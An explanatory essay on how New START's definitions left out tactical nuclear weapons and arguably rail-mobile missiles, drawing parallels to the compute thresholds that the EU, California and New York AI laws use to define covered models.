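# How New START and AI laws define what they cover, and whether future systems fall outside

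## How a treaty or a law sets its own scope

A scope clause, together with the definitions in a treaty or law, determines what the rules cover. Drafters usually write it with existing things in mind, because those are the things they can describe, count and debate. Weapons and software continue to change after the text is written, so a rule based on current systems may not cover later ones.

New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, is a useful case because it ran its whole course, from 2011 to 2026, and anyone can now compare its text with what the two countries went on to build. Laws on advanced AI are still new. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that identify the most powerful AI models largely by the amount of computation used to make them.

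New START put no limit on tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield, and it never mentioned rail-mobile missiles, which are carried on railway cars and launched from them. These two well-known omissions differ in kind, because in 2010 the United States and Russia both owned tactical weapons, as the negotiators knew, but neither owned a rail-mobile missile.

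### New START and its three limits

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It replaced the 1991 START treaty, which had expired in December 2009. The two sides had seven years to meet the new limits, and both announced that they had done so by February 2018. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five more years, which the two governments agreed on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire.

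Russia suspended implementation of New START in February 2023. In September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for one more year. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026), the arms control specialist Amy Woolf notes that this left the two countries with no legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces. No agreement has replaced the treaty. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association reported in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was not negotiating with either Russia or China.

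While it lasted, the treaty held each side to three central limits:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

New START covers ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early and then coast along an arc towards the target. Some are based on land (intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs) and some on submarines (submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or SLBMs). A launcher is the equipment that holds a missile, readies it and fires it, such as an underground silo, a submarine tube or a very large truck. "Deployed" roughly means loaded. When a crew lifts a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both become non-deployed, and the owner has five days to tell the other side.

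In July 2009 the two presidents agreed on two limits, one for delivery vehicles and one for warheads. The negotiators later added a third, the limit of 800, to guard against "breakout", in which one side keeps empty launchers in reserve and loads them quickly. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but it required them to stay at declared sites. Because launchers were limited, a hidden stock of missiles would also have been much less useful.

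New START's limit of 1,550 warheads did not use "warhead" in its ordinary sense. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the State Department prepared for the Senate, calls a warhead "a unit of account". On missiles, inspectors counted reentry vehicles, the cones that protect weapons as they fall back through the atmosphere, whether the explosive inside was nuclear or conventional. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. Neither country kept its bombers loaded from day to day, so a literal count would have been zero, and the negotiators settled on one. The treaty therefore counted an empty bomber as a warhead but did not count a hydrogen bomb in a storage bunker. The negotiators chose these results knowingly, but the 1,550 figure alone gave readers a poor idea of what the limit covered.

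New START never defines "strategic offensive arms", the phrase that names its subject. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that "strategic" generally refers to intercontinental range, while "offensive" excludes missile defences. The drafters instead listed the models of missile and bomber that each side already had, then defined the categories "so as to capture any modernized replacements". They were therefore planning for future missiles and bombers, though not necessarily for other new kinds of weapon.

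### Strategic and tactical

New START covered strategic nuclear weapons but not tactical ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* distinguishes the two by purpose, range and explosive power. Strategic weapons let each country threaten the other's central military, industrial and leadership sites from far away. Tactical weapons, also called non-strategic, usually had less explosive power and a shorter range, and troops were to use them on the battlefield or in the surrounding region. During the Cold War, American tactical weapons included nuclear mines and artillery shells.

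Purpose is hard to inspect, so New START's definitions rely on features that inspectors and satellites can check. The treaty defines an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of Russia. That figure was also the upper limit of the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. After the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, no treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges just under 5,500 kilometres, even though New START's text had not changed.

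A bomber was covered if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling, or if it was equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. In every case the definition sorted weapons by what carried them, regardless of explosive power. In late 2019 the US Navy began to put a small number of low-yield warheads on its submarine missiles. Each counted as one warhead toward New START's limit of 1,550 because of the missile it sat on, even though a warhead of that size might sound tactical.

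### How developers train and run an AI model

AI laws also set a measurable threshold, which takes some background to understand. Most of the systems these laws address are language models or closely related systems. A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

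At first the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. During training, the developer's computers work through trillions of tokens, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training, on chosen examples and on tasks with answers that a computer can grade, turn the predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or carry out a job. The developer then freezes the parameters and lets people use the model, a stage called inference. The model predicts one token at a time until it has written an answer.

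All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. A standard estimate puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.) This is only an estimate. For example, some models use only a fraction of their parameters on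 any one token, and for those the formula should include only the number used per token.

Inference doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP, not counting the compute needed to process the question. The model would have to generate about 45 billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did.

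### Why AI laws count compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the California and New York laws, so the 400-billion-parameter model above would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones.

Lawmakers liked training compute as a measure partly because it is available early. A developer can calculate it from the plan for a training run before the run starts, and can check it afterwards against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Tests of what a model can do can't be run until the model exists, so a law that relied on them alone would leave a developer unsure whether it applied until the developer had paid for the training.

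Compute also tracked ability in the years before these laws. Models trained with more of it were, fairly reliably, better at nearly everything, so a threshold near the top of the range covered the most capable models without requiring a legal definition of "capable". The threshold also spared small developers, since nobody reaches 10^25 FLOP without intending to.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on the regulation of general-purpose AI, describes the compute threshold as an "initial filter", a rough way to pick out the models worth a closer look. It also considers alternatives, including risk estimates, capability tests, counts of parameters or data, and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw compute figure for improvements in training methods. Risk estimates and capability tests are closer to what regulators worry about, but they are much harder to define in a statute, and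 two competent assessors can disagree about them far more easily than about a count of operations.

Like the 5,500-kilometre range in New START, the compute threshold in an AI law stands in for a danger that is harder to measure. The compute threshold is much more likely to become outdated, because it relies on a link between compute and ability that researchers observed in particular years with particular methods. As methods improve, developers get the same ability out of less compute. The 5,500-kilometre figure was based on geography, which has not changed.

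### Three ways to escape a rule

There is more than one way a system can fall outside a rule, or beyond its reach in practice. They need different fixes.

One way something can fall outside a treaty or law is by deliberate exclusion, where the drafters knew about it and chose to leave it out. For example, a landlord who bans only dogs knows that tenants may also keep cats. A tenant with a cat is not using a loophole, and a neighbour who dislikes cats will have to persuade the landlord to change the policy.

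When a procedure is missing, the definition covers the thing, but nobody has written the rules for counting, inspecting or reporting it. Suppose a car park charges "all vehicles" and its ticket machine has buttons only for cars and vans. The driver of a horse-drawn carriage owes a fee, but someone still has to set the price and add a button.

A definitional gap is more awkward, because something serves the same purpose as the regulated things but meets none of the definitions. A smoking ban that defines smoking as burning tobacco does not cover an e-cigarette, which heats a liquid without burning anything. A restaurant owner may feel sure that the ban ought to apply, but it will not until the legislature rewrites the text.

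New START deliberately excluded tactical nuclear weapons. It also lacked a specific procedure for rail-mobile missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the general definition of a launcher would have covered such a missile, but the two countries would have had to agree on which monitoring rules applied to it. The treaty's definitions also had gaps, and by 2019 American officials were complaining about new Russian weapons that fitted none of its categories.

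Accidental gaps and deliberate exclusions are not always easy to tell apart. If drafters notice a gap and choose to leave it, it becomes a deliberate exclusion, but the text reads the same as if they had never noticed. Only the record of what the drafters knew and wanted shows the difference. For tactical weapons, that record begins with a joint statement by Presidents Obama and Medvedev in London in April 2009, a year before the signing, on what the new treaty would cover.

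## Find out why something was left out: tactical nuclear weapons

In London, Obama and Medvedev agreed that the new treaty would cover "the reduction and limitation of strategic offensive arms", set lower limits than the 2002 Moscow Treaty, and draw on experience with START for its verification measures. The Obama administration's one-page *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and Russia Regarding Negotiations* (2009) records this agreement but does not mention tactical weapons. The text alone does not show whether the presidents decided against including them or never discussed them.

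Other records show that the omission was deliberate. Six days later Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told a conference that "strategic offensive arms" meant land-based and submarine-launched missiles, bombers, and their warheads, as the Arms Control Association reported. Her list did not include nuclear torpedoes or short-range bombs. On 6 April 2010, two days before New START was signed, the Pentagon published its Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy. The Heritage Foundation's *Beware the Next U.S.–Russian Arms Control Treaty* quotes the review's plan to hold further talks with Russia after ratification on "all nuclear weapons", including non-strategic ones. So the American government had already put in writing that it meant to take up tactical weapons later.

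### An old dividing line

The two governments had mostly kept to strategic weapons since they began limiting nuclear arms, as in the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979, START in 1991 and the Moscow Treaty in 2002. A chapter from *Tactical Nuclear Weapons and NATO* on the Brookings website notes that the INF Treaty of 1987 was the exception. Even that treaty abolished only missiles and launchers, not the warheads they carried.

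Negotiators on both sides knew these weapons well. In the early 1990s both countries had promised, without a treaty, to eliminate several kinds of them. The promises were not legally binding, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2010), though Russia said in 2005 that it had cut its tactical arsenal to a quarter of its 1991 size. When the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, it also urged the president to help Russia account for and secure its tactical weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on New START (2010) made much the same recommendation and cited the earlier passage as its model.

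Precedent therefore confirms that the negotiators knew they were leaving out tactical nuclear weapons. It only partly explains why, because earlier negotiators must have had their own reasons for excluding them.

### The deadline

Of the reasons officials have given, shortage of time has the best support in the documents. START was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and in April the presidents wrote that they intended to finish the new treaty before then, which left eight months. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton later told senators that a treaty covering tactical weapons "would have taken much longer to complete", and the Foreign Relations Committee accepted her explanation. She was defending a finished treaty by then, but the deadline already appeared in the April statement.

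New START came into force late even though it left out tactical weapons. On 4 December 2009, with START about to lapse, Obama and Medvedev (2009), in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Dmitry A. Medvedev*, could promise only that a new treaty would enter into force "at the earliest possible date". That took another fourteen months, during which American inspectors had no access to Russian missile bases. Extra months of bargaining over tactical weapons would have prolonged this gap in inspections.

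But the governments were partly responsible for the rush. In 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the committee there was "plenty of time" to settle what would follow START, and talks between 2006 and 2008 produced no agreement. The deadline also doesn't explain why older treaties left out tactical weapons. START, for example, left them out even though its negotiators worked through most of the 1980s.

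The committee also wrote that the American side had followed the advice of the Strategic Posture Commission, an expert panel that Congress had set up. But the commission published its final report in May 2009, a month after the presidents had announced the narrow scope in their London statement. Its advice may have encouraged the Americans to keep to that scope.

### Lopsided numbers and stored warheads

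Russia had far more tactical weapons than the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the treaty counted more than 2,000 operational Russian weapons against about 200 American ones in Europe. The Brookings chapter gives a wider count of as many as 3,700 to 5,400 Russian warheads, many of which may have been old and close to retirement. It estimates that Russia had enough aircraft, ships and launchers to carry about 2,100 of them. The American arsenal was shrinking to a single type, the B-61 bomb.

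For 2025, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated just under 1,500 Russian tactical warheads and about 200 American ones, roughly half of them in Europe. Russia does not publish a count, so the apparent fall in its arsenal since 2010 may be due as much to changes in how the warheads are counted as to dismantling.

This imbalance ruled out equal ceilings like those in New START. An equal limit of 500 tactical weapons would have required Russia to give up three-quarters of its operational stock, and the United States little or nothing. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia also kept these weapons partly to make up for what it saw as weak conventional forces. American negotiators would have had to offer something other than cuts in tactical weapons, such as limits on missile defence, which would have made the negotiation much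 broader.

Verification would also have been difficult, even if the numbers had been equal. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for each type. Every Soviet SS-24 missile, for example, counted as ten warheads, however many it carried. New START came closer to counting actual warheads. The inspected country declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. They could do this up to ten times a year.

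Both methods start from a large object that is hard to hide, which tactical weapons mostly lack. A fighter aircraft that can drop a nuclear bomb can usually drop an ordinary one too, and the nuclear bomb is normally kept in storage. An inspector could count every aircraft at a base and still not know how many nuclear bombs the country owned. To find out, inspectors would have to enter the storage bunkers and tell a real warhead from a dummy without learning secret details of its design. They would also need some assurance that no other bunker held more.

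Bomber weapons, like tactical nuclear weapons, were kept in storage, and New START simply counted one warhead per bomber. That rule would not have worked for tactical weapons, because most of their carriers were ordinary military aircraft and ships. Brown, Moon and Sokov (2022) write that a treaty counting the warheads themselves would be a significant change from earlier agreements, which all focused on delivery vehicles.

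### What each side wanted first

Russia attached conditions to any talks on tactical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' 2012 *New Report* criticised both sides' positions for obstructing reductions. Russia wanted American bombs out of Europe before it would cut its own tactical forces, while NATO made its own further cuts conditional on Russian cuts. Russia also wanted to discuss missile defences, long-range conventional weapons and the arsenals of other nuclear powers before agreeing to any further reductions.

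The American bombs in Europe also raised a problem with allies. They were part of the United States' commitment to NATO, and the US government held that the alliance should discuss any change in their deployment before negotiators raised it with Russia. Those discussions would have been slow, and in 2009 the negotiators had eight months until their deadline.

Some of these explanations are better supported than others. The deadline appears in the April 2009 statement, and anyone can check the precedents in the older treaties. New START's counting rule for bombers shows that the negotiators had trouble with stored warheads, but the April statement does not give this as a reason for leaving tactical weapons out. The evidence for the other three reasons (the imbalance, Russia's conditions and consultation with NATO) is mostly testimony and analysis from 2010 or later, much of it about why a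 future treaty would be difficult. All three may well have influenced the presidents in London, but their statement does not show that they did.

### The argument in the Senate

When the treaty reached the Senate in 2010, its critics argued that leaving out tactical weapons would matter more as strategic arsenals shrank. The arithmetic supports this. If Russia has 2,000 tactical weapons, the United States has 200, and each side also has 6,000 strategic warheads, the limit under START, the totals are 8,000 and 6,200, a Russian lead of about 1.3 to 1. With the same tactical arsenals and New START's limit of 1,550 strategic warheads each, the totals are 3,550 and 1,750, or about 2 to 1. At 1,000 each, a level that many analysts had hoped New START would reach, Russia's lead would be 2.5 to 1.

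Defenders of the treaty replied that such totals add together very different weapons. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, said that most of Russia's tactical weapons had very short ranges, were for air defence at home, faced China or sat in storage. None of those could reach the United States, and few threatened much of Europe. This is a fair answer to concerns about a strike on the United States, but it is less comforting for NATO members on Russia's border, which short-range weapons can reach. Even so, Lithuania's foreign minister supported the treaty. He called it "a prologue" to talks on tactical weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

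Some senators wanted to write those talks into the treaty. George LeMieux and Saxby Chambliss proposed a new paragraph requiring both countries to open negotiations on the imbalance in tactical weapons within a year of ratification, according to the Congressional Record. James Risch proposed adding the subject to the preamble. John Kerry, the committee's chairman, told Risch that he agreed with the substance but objected to amending the treaty. Any change to the text would have needed Russia's consent and could have reopened the whole negotiation. The Senate rejected the amendments.

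Kerry's side argued that ratification had to come before talks on tactical weapons. One senator defending the treaty said that if the United States failed to ratify a treaty on strategic weapons and then asked Russia to give up its tactical advantage, "They are going to laugh at us" (Congressional Record, 2010). The senator also quoted Defense Secretary Robert Gates as saying that tactical reductions would never happen without New START. Two former defence secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger, had testified in April that tactical weapons belonged in the next treaty. They had led the Strategic Posture Commission, so they were also defending their own advice.

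The argument was sound, but it showed only that ratification was necessary for tactical talks, not that it would be enough. Senators who wanted more assurance got a condition attached to ratification.

In October the committee had recommended addressing tactical weapons only in a declaration, which expresses the Senate's wishes but binds nobody. By the final vote on 22 December, senators had made it one of the conditions that "shall be binding upon the President" (U.S. Senate, 2010). Before the treaty entered into force, the president had to certify that the United States would consult its NATO allies and then, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, seek to open negotiations with Russia on tactical weapons. The talks were to address the imbalance and to secure and reduce the weapons in a way that each side could verify. The president also had to report to the Senate every year on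 the steps taken and why no agreement yet existed.

LeMieux's amendment would have obliged Russia to negotiate. The condition required the president only to *seek to initiate* talks, and it placed no duty on Russia, which American law could not compel to negotiate. The Heritage Foundation described the condition as an order to begin negotiations within a year, which overstates it.

### What came of the condition

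Obama gave the certification in his *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* on 2 February 2011, three days before New START entered into force (Obama, 2011). The Air & Space Forces Association's *From Strategic to Tactical* quotes it in almost the same words the Senate had written, along with Gottemoeller's assurance the previous month that preparations for a dialogue were "intensifying".

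By December 2011 she was calling this a "homework period". She said in an interview for RIA Novosti's *U.S. preparing for tactical nuclear cuts in future arms deal with Russia* (2011) that the United States was preparing for new negotiations but was not ready to begin them. The Senate's one-year mark passed on 5 February 2012. That month a working group of experts wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Addressing Nonstrategic Nuclear Forces* that the two governments had not yet begun active official talks on the issue.

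The administration arguably met the condition, since preparing for talks can be seen as part of seeking them and the Senate had not defined how hard the president must try. But the result was the same as if the administration had breached it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress was still urging the government at the end of 2012, in the defence authorisation act for 2013, to pursue negotiations on Russia's deployed and stored tactical weapons.

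In Berlin in June 2013, Obama proposed negotiating with Russia to cut deployed strategic weapons by up to a third. Russia showed little interest. In March 2014 it annexed Crimea, and in July the United States accused it of violating the INF Treaty, after which few people in Congress saw any point in a new negotiation. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said Russia would have to address concerns about its tactical weapons before the United States would negotiate further strategic cuts. Negotiators had put off the subject of tactical weapons in 2009 to finish a strategic treaty quickly, and it was now an obstacle to the next one.

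The two governments came closest to limiting tactical weapons in October 2020, four months before New START was due to expire. The Trump administration wanted a cap on all nuclear warheads, including tactical ones, in return for extending the treaty. On 20 October the Russian foreign ministry offered to extend New START for a year and freeze each side's total number of warheads during that time, provided the United States added no other conditions. The State Department welcomed the offer and asked to meet at once to finish a verifiable agreement.

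The two sides never settled what that word required. To verify a freeze, they would have had to agree which warheads counted, declare how many they had, and find a way to check the declarations, which again raised the problem of inspecting storage bunkers. Russia regarded the American demands as new conditions. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and extended New START for five years without a freeze. The episode lends some support to the verification argument, because both governments had accepted in principle that tactical weapons would be included and still could not agree on how to count them. It is not a clean test, because the American election two weeks after the offer also made agreement harder.

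The Biden administration wanted the next treaty to cover all nuclear weapons and to count the warheads themselves, according to Brown and colleagues. They add that the treaty had to include tactical weapons in practice, because the Senate insisted on it and an agreement without them would be hard to get approved. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the talks before the United States and Russia had agreed on anything.

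### What the three governments want now

Russia's 2025 offer to keep to New START's central limits would have left out tactical nuclear weapons, as the treaty did. The United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The article reports that by August 2026 Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals.

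China does not want to take part in reductions, on the grounds that the United States and Russia have far more nuclear weapons than it does. It has consistently rejected the three-way treaty that Trump has sought since his first term. Much of the dispute has therefore moved from which weapons a successor to New START should cover to which countries should join it.

The Shenzhen summit did not change this. The three leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump had opened by saying that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xi spoke of preventing nuclear war and maintaining strategic stability. The declaration,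 published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has one sentence on the promised dialogue, which also covers preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The London statement of 2009 named the subject of a treaty, required the negotiators to report by July and set a target of December. The Shenzhen declaration has no timetable and does not mention a treaty. It also does not distinguish strategic weapons from tactical ones, but since there is no scope clause to interpret yet, this does not show a decision to include both.

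### Three questions to ask about an omission

The history of tactical weapons suggests a test for anything that a treaty or law leaves out:

- Did the drafters know about it?
- Did they record a reason for leaving it out?
- Did anyone take on a duty to come back to it?

There is very strong evidence that New START's drafters knew about tactical nuclear weapons when they left them out, since the United States and Russia both owned such weapons and had made public promises about them.

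A recorded reason is useful because people can later check whether it still applies. The START deadline stopped being a reason for leaving out tactical weapons once New START was in force, but stored warheads were still difficult to verify in 2020. Anyone who thought the official explanation was complete would have expected talks on tactical weapons fairly soon after ratification.

The duty to return to the omitted subject needs the closest reading, including who owes it, what they must do, and when it ends. Here the American president owed it to the Senate, and Russia had no such duty. The president had to report every year until the two countries reached an agreement on tactical weapons or New START ended. New START ended first, which ended the duty to report.

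## Read the definition against a system nobody has: rail-mobile missiles

New START did not mention rail-mobile missiles, but it could still have covered them, because its limits applied to any missile or launcher that met certain definitions. Several people read those definitions in 2010 to see whether they included a missile on a train, and they did not all agree.

The negotiators' knowledge and motives helped to explain why New START omitted tactical weapons. They are less useful for rail-mobile missiles, because there were no missile trains in 2010. Whether the treaty covers them depends almost entirely on its wording.

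### Missile trains before New START

The Soviet Union once had missile trains. In the mid-1980s it began to deploy the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile that could sit in a silo or on a railcar, along with a smaller missile carried on trucks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States worried that it could not find such missiles in a war and might not be able to count them in peacetime. It proposed that START ban mobile ICBMs. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides settled on a limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs. START also let each side keep up to 250 missiles and 110 launchers in reserve for its mobile forces, of which no more than 125 missiles and 18 launchers could be for trains.

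In 1987 the United States began to develop a mobile version of its Peacekeeper missile, which also carried ten warheads, and considered basing it on trains. It dropped the plan and put its Peacekeepers in fixed silos, where the last of them stayed until 2005. The two sides still classed the Peacekeeper as a mobile missile under START.

Because START had special ceilings for mobile missiles, its drafters had to define mobile launchers exactly. The State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a mobile launcher as either a road-mobile launcher or a rail-mobile launcher. A rail-mobile launcher was an erector-launcher, the machinery that raises a missile upright and fires it, plus "the railcar or flatcar on which it is mounted". The annex also defines a rail garrison, the parking sites inside it, the railcars that help prepare a launch, and a "train of standard configuration", which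 had a specified number of launchers and supporting cars.

Russia later scrapped its trains. It had 36 rail launchers at the peak, according to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on New START. Meduza's *Russia suspends development of its next-gen rail-mobile ICBM complex* (2017) puts the number of trains at 12, which would mean three launchers on each. START II, a follow-on treaty, would have required Russia to eliminate or convert all its launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs by 2003. It never took effect, but Russia and the United States went on destroying the trains together under an American assistance programme, and the last SS-24 launcher was gone by the end of 2007.

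The New START negotiators dropped the separate ceilings for mobile missiles. The committee explained that START had needed a definition of rail-mobile missiles to make those ceilings work, but New START's limits did not distinguish between kinds of ICBM launcher. Defense Secretary Gates wrote to the senators that the treaty did not mention rail-mobile missiles "because neither Party currently deploys ICBMs in that mode".

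### Reading the definitions in order

New START's definitions are in Part One of its Protocol, which has the same legal force as the treaty. Only a few of the 90 numbered paragraphs matter here. Suppose a country puts a ballistic missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres on a railcar.

The missile is an ICBM under paragraph 37 because it is based on land and has a range above 5,500 kilometres. The definition does not depend on what the missile is launched from.

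Paragraph 28 defines an ICBM launcher by its function, as anything "intended or used" to hold an ICBM, prepare it for launch and fire it. A railcar fitted with an erector-launcher meets this definition. Because the definition includes the word "intended", the railcar counts even if it has never fired a missile.

Under paragraph 14, a launcher is deployed if it contains an ICBM, unless it is for testing or training or is at a space launch site. Under paragraph 13, an ICBM is deployed if it is in or on a deployed launcher. The loaded railcar therefore counts as one launcher toward the 800 limit, its missile counts as one toward the 700 limit, and the missile's warheads count toward the 1,550 limit.

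If the crew removes the missile, the railcar falls under paragraph 49, which defines a non-deployed launcher as any launcher for testing, training or space launches, plus any other ICBM launcher that does not contain a deployed missile. The only exception is a "soft-site" launcher, which START's definitions describe as a fixed land-based launcher other than a silo. A railcar is not fixed, so it still counts toward the limit of 800 when empty.

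Up to this point the definitions work well, but paragraph 45 defines a narrower term, "mobile launcher of ICBMs", as an erector-launcher and "the self-propelled device on which it is mounted". Unlike a missile truck, a railcar has no engine and needs a locomotive to move it. A launcher on a railcar is therefore an ICBM launcher, and it is mobile, but it is not a "mobile launcher of ICBMs". Paragraph 16, on deployed mobile launchers, and paragraph 51, on non-deployed ones, both build on paragraph 45.

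START's definition of a road-mobile launcher included one mounted on a "self-propelled or trailer chassis". New START's drafters kept the self-propelled vehicle and dropped both the trailer and the railcar. They made the same cut in paragraph 57, which defines the factories that assemble mobile launchers, so the change does not look like a drafting slip.

### Ford's two claims

On 26 April 2010, eighteen days after the signing, Christopher Ford (2010) argued in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* that missile trains might escape the treaty's limits. Ford had been a State Department official under President George W. Bush. He took the danger seriously because the Soviet Union had built such trains, India had fired shorter-range missiles from railcars, and China had studied the idea.

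Ford made two claims, and the weaker one concerned empty launchers. Under paragraph 51, an empty railcar is not a non-deployed mobile launcher because it is not self-propelled. Ford concluded that it would fall outside the limit of 800. Since the treaty also sets no limit on spare missiles, he described an "add-water-and-stir" breakout in which a country could keep as many empty trains and nearby missiles as it liked and load them within hours.

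The stronger claim was that even a loaded train might not count. Ford accepted that the words of Article II, which sets the three limits, gave "a decent argument" for counting it. But the limit of 800 applies to "deployed and non-deployed ICBM launchers", and Ford wrote that the Protocol defines neither phrase, although it does define deployed and non-deployed *mobile* launchers. He inferred that anything mobile had to meet the definition of a mobile launcher to count. If a railcar was not a launcher under the treaty, the missile on it was not on a deployed launcher, so the missile would not count toward the limit of 700 and its warheads would not count toward the limit of 1,550.

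Ford presented all this as a possible reading, said he hoped he was wrong, and offered to publish a rebuttal from the administration on his website.

### Which reading the text supports

The State Department replied that the general definition of an ICBM launcher was deliberately broad. It covered every such launcher, including one on a railcar if either country built one again, and the missiles and warheads would count too. The committee reviewed the definitions itself and came to the same conclusion.

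They were right, and Ford's stronger claim is the easier one to answer, because it depends on two terms being undefined and the Protocol defines both. Paragraph 14 defines a "deployed launcher of ICBMs" and paragraph 49 a "non-deployed launcher of ICBMs". These differ from the phrases in Article II only in word order, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* treats them as synonyms. Ford quoted from both paragraphs elsewhere in the same article. He also complained that the definitions were circular, with deployed missiles defined by deployed launchers and vice versa. They are not circular, because the definition in paragraph 14 depends only on whether a launcher contains an ICBM, and paragraph 37 defines an ICBM without using the word "deployed".

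The claim about empty trains also fails under paragraph 49. Article II limits non-deployed *ICBM launchers*, so paragraph 49 is the relevant definition. Ford is right that paragraph 51 does not cover an empty railcar, but that exempts the railcar only from rules that use the term "mobile launcher of ICBMs", and the three central limits do not use it.

Comparing New START with START strengthens the case. START defined a deployed launcher as either a silo launcher or a deployed mobile launcher. If New START's drafters had kept that list while narrowing "mobile" to self-propelled vehicles, the list would not have covered a railcar, and Ford would have been right. Instead, they replaced the list with a general test and copied START's definition of an ICBM launcher word for word. START also had detailed provisions for the SS-24 trains, so it would be strange to read the same definition in New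 START as excluding a train.

Two arguments still support Ford's side. The first is that START named rail launchers and New START did not, and lawyers often take the removal of a word as a sign that the drafters meant to exclude what it named. The inference is weak here because the words were removed from a definition that the limits no longer used, and because Gates had given an ordinary reason for leaving them out.

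The other is a remark in the *Article-by-Article Analysis* that the term "ICBM launcher" includes "both silo launchers of ICBMs and mobile launchers of ICBMs". Anyone who took that as a complete list could argue that a railcar is neither. But "includes" normally introduces examples, and the *Analysis* is an American commentary that Russia never agreed to. In Ford's favor, the statement that the differently ordered phrases are synonyms comes from the same commentary, though it is hard to see what else they could mean.

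Even if Ford had been right about empty trains, a sudden breakout would have been difficult. Russia was then adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force, according to the Congressional Research Service, so thirty spare missiles would have taken more than three years to produce. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, record its serial number in a shared database, and keep it at a declared site. These rules would have let the United States see the stockpile growing, though they would not have stopped Russia from building the trains.

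### The Senate's understanding

The committee did not believe that the United States and Russia disagreed about any of this. It recommended putting the point in writing anyway, "rather than take this for granted". The result was an "understanding", a statement by one country of how it reads a treaty, which the president had to include in the American instrument of ratification, the formal document that the two governments exchange to bring a treaty into force. The wording first appeared in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, and the full Senate kept it unchanged when it approved the treaty in December 2010. It has four parts:

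- Any ballistic missile launched from a train, with a range above 5,500 kilometres, is an ICBM under paragraph 37, and the central limits apply to it.
- An erector-launcher and its railcar or flatcar together make an ICBM launcher under paragraph 28, and the central limits apply to that too.
- If either country produces such a system, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about the treaty, will settle how the rest of the treaty applies to it.
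- If the resulting agreement creates rights or duties that differ significantly from those for mobile launchers, it is an amendment and must go to the Senate.

The second part repeats START's phrase about the railcar or flatcar almost word for word. A launcher towed behind a lorry would also have counted under paragraph 28, but the United States never stated this in an understanding.

The commission could change the Protocol by itself only if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Rules for trains that closely followed the rules for trucks might have met that condition. Rules like START's, with rail garrisons and standard trains, probably would not have, so they would have needed approval from two-thirds of the senators voting.

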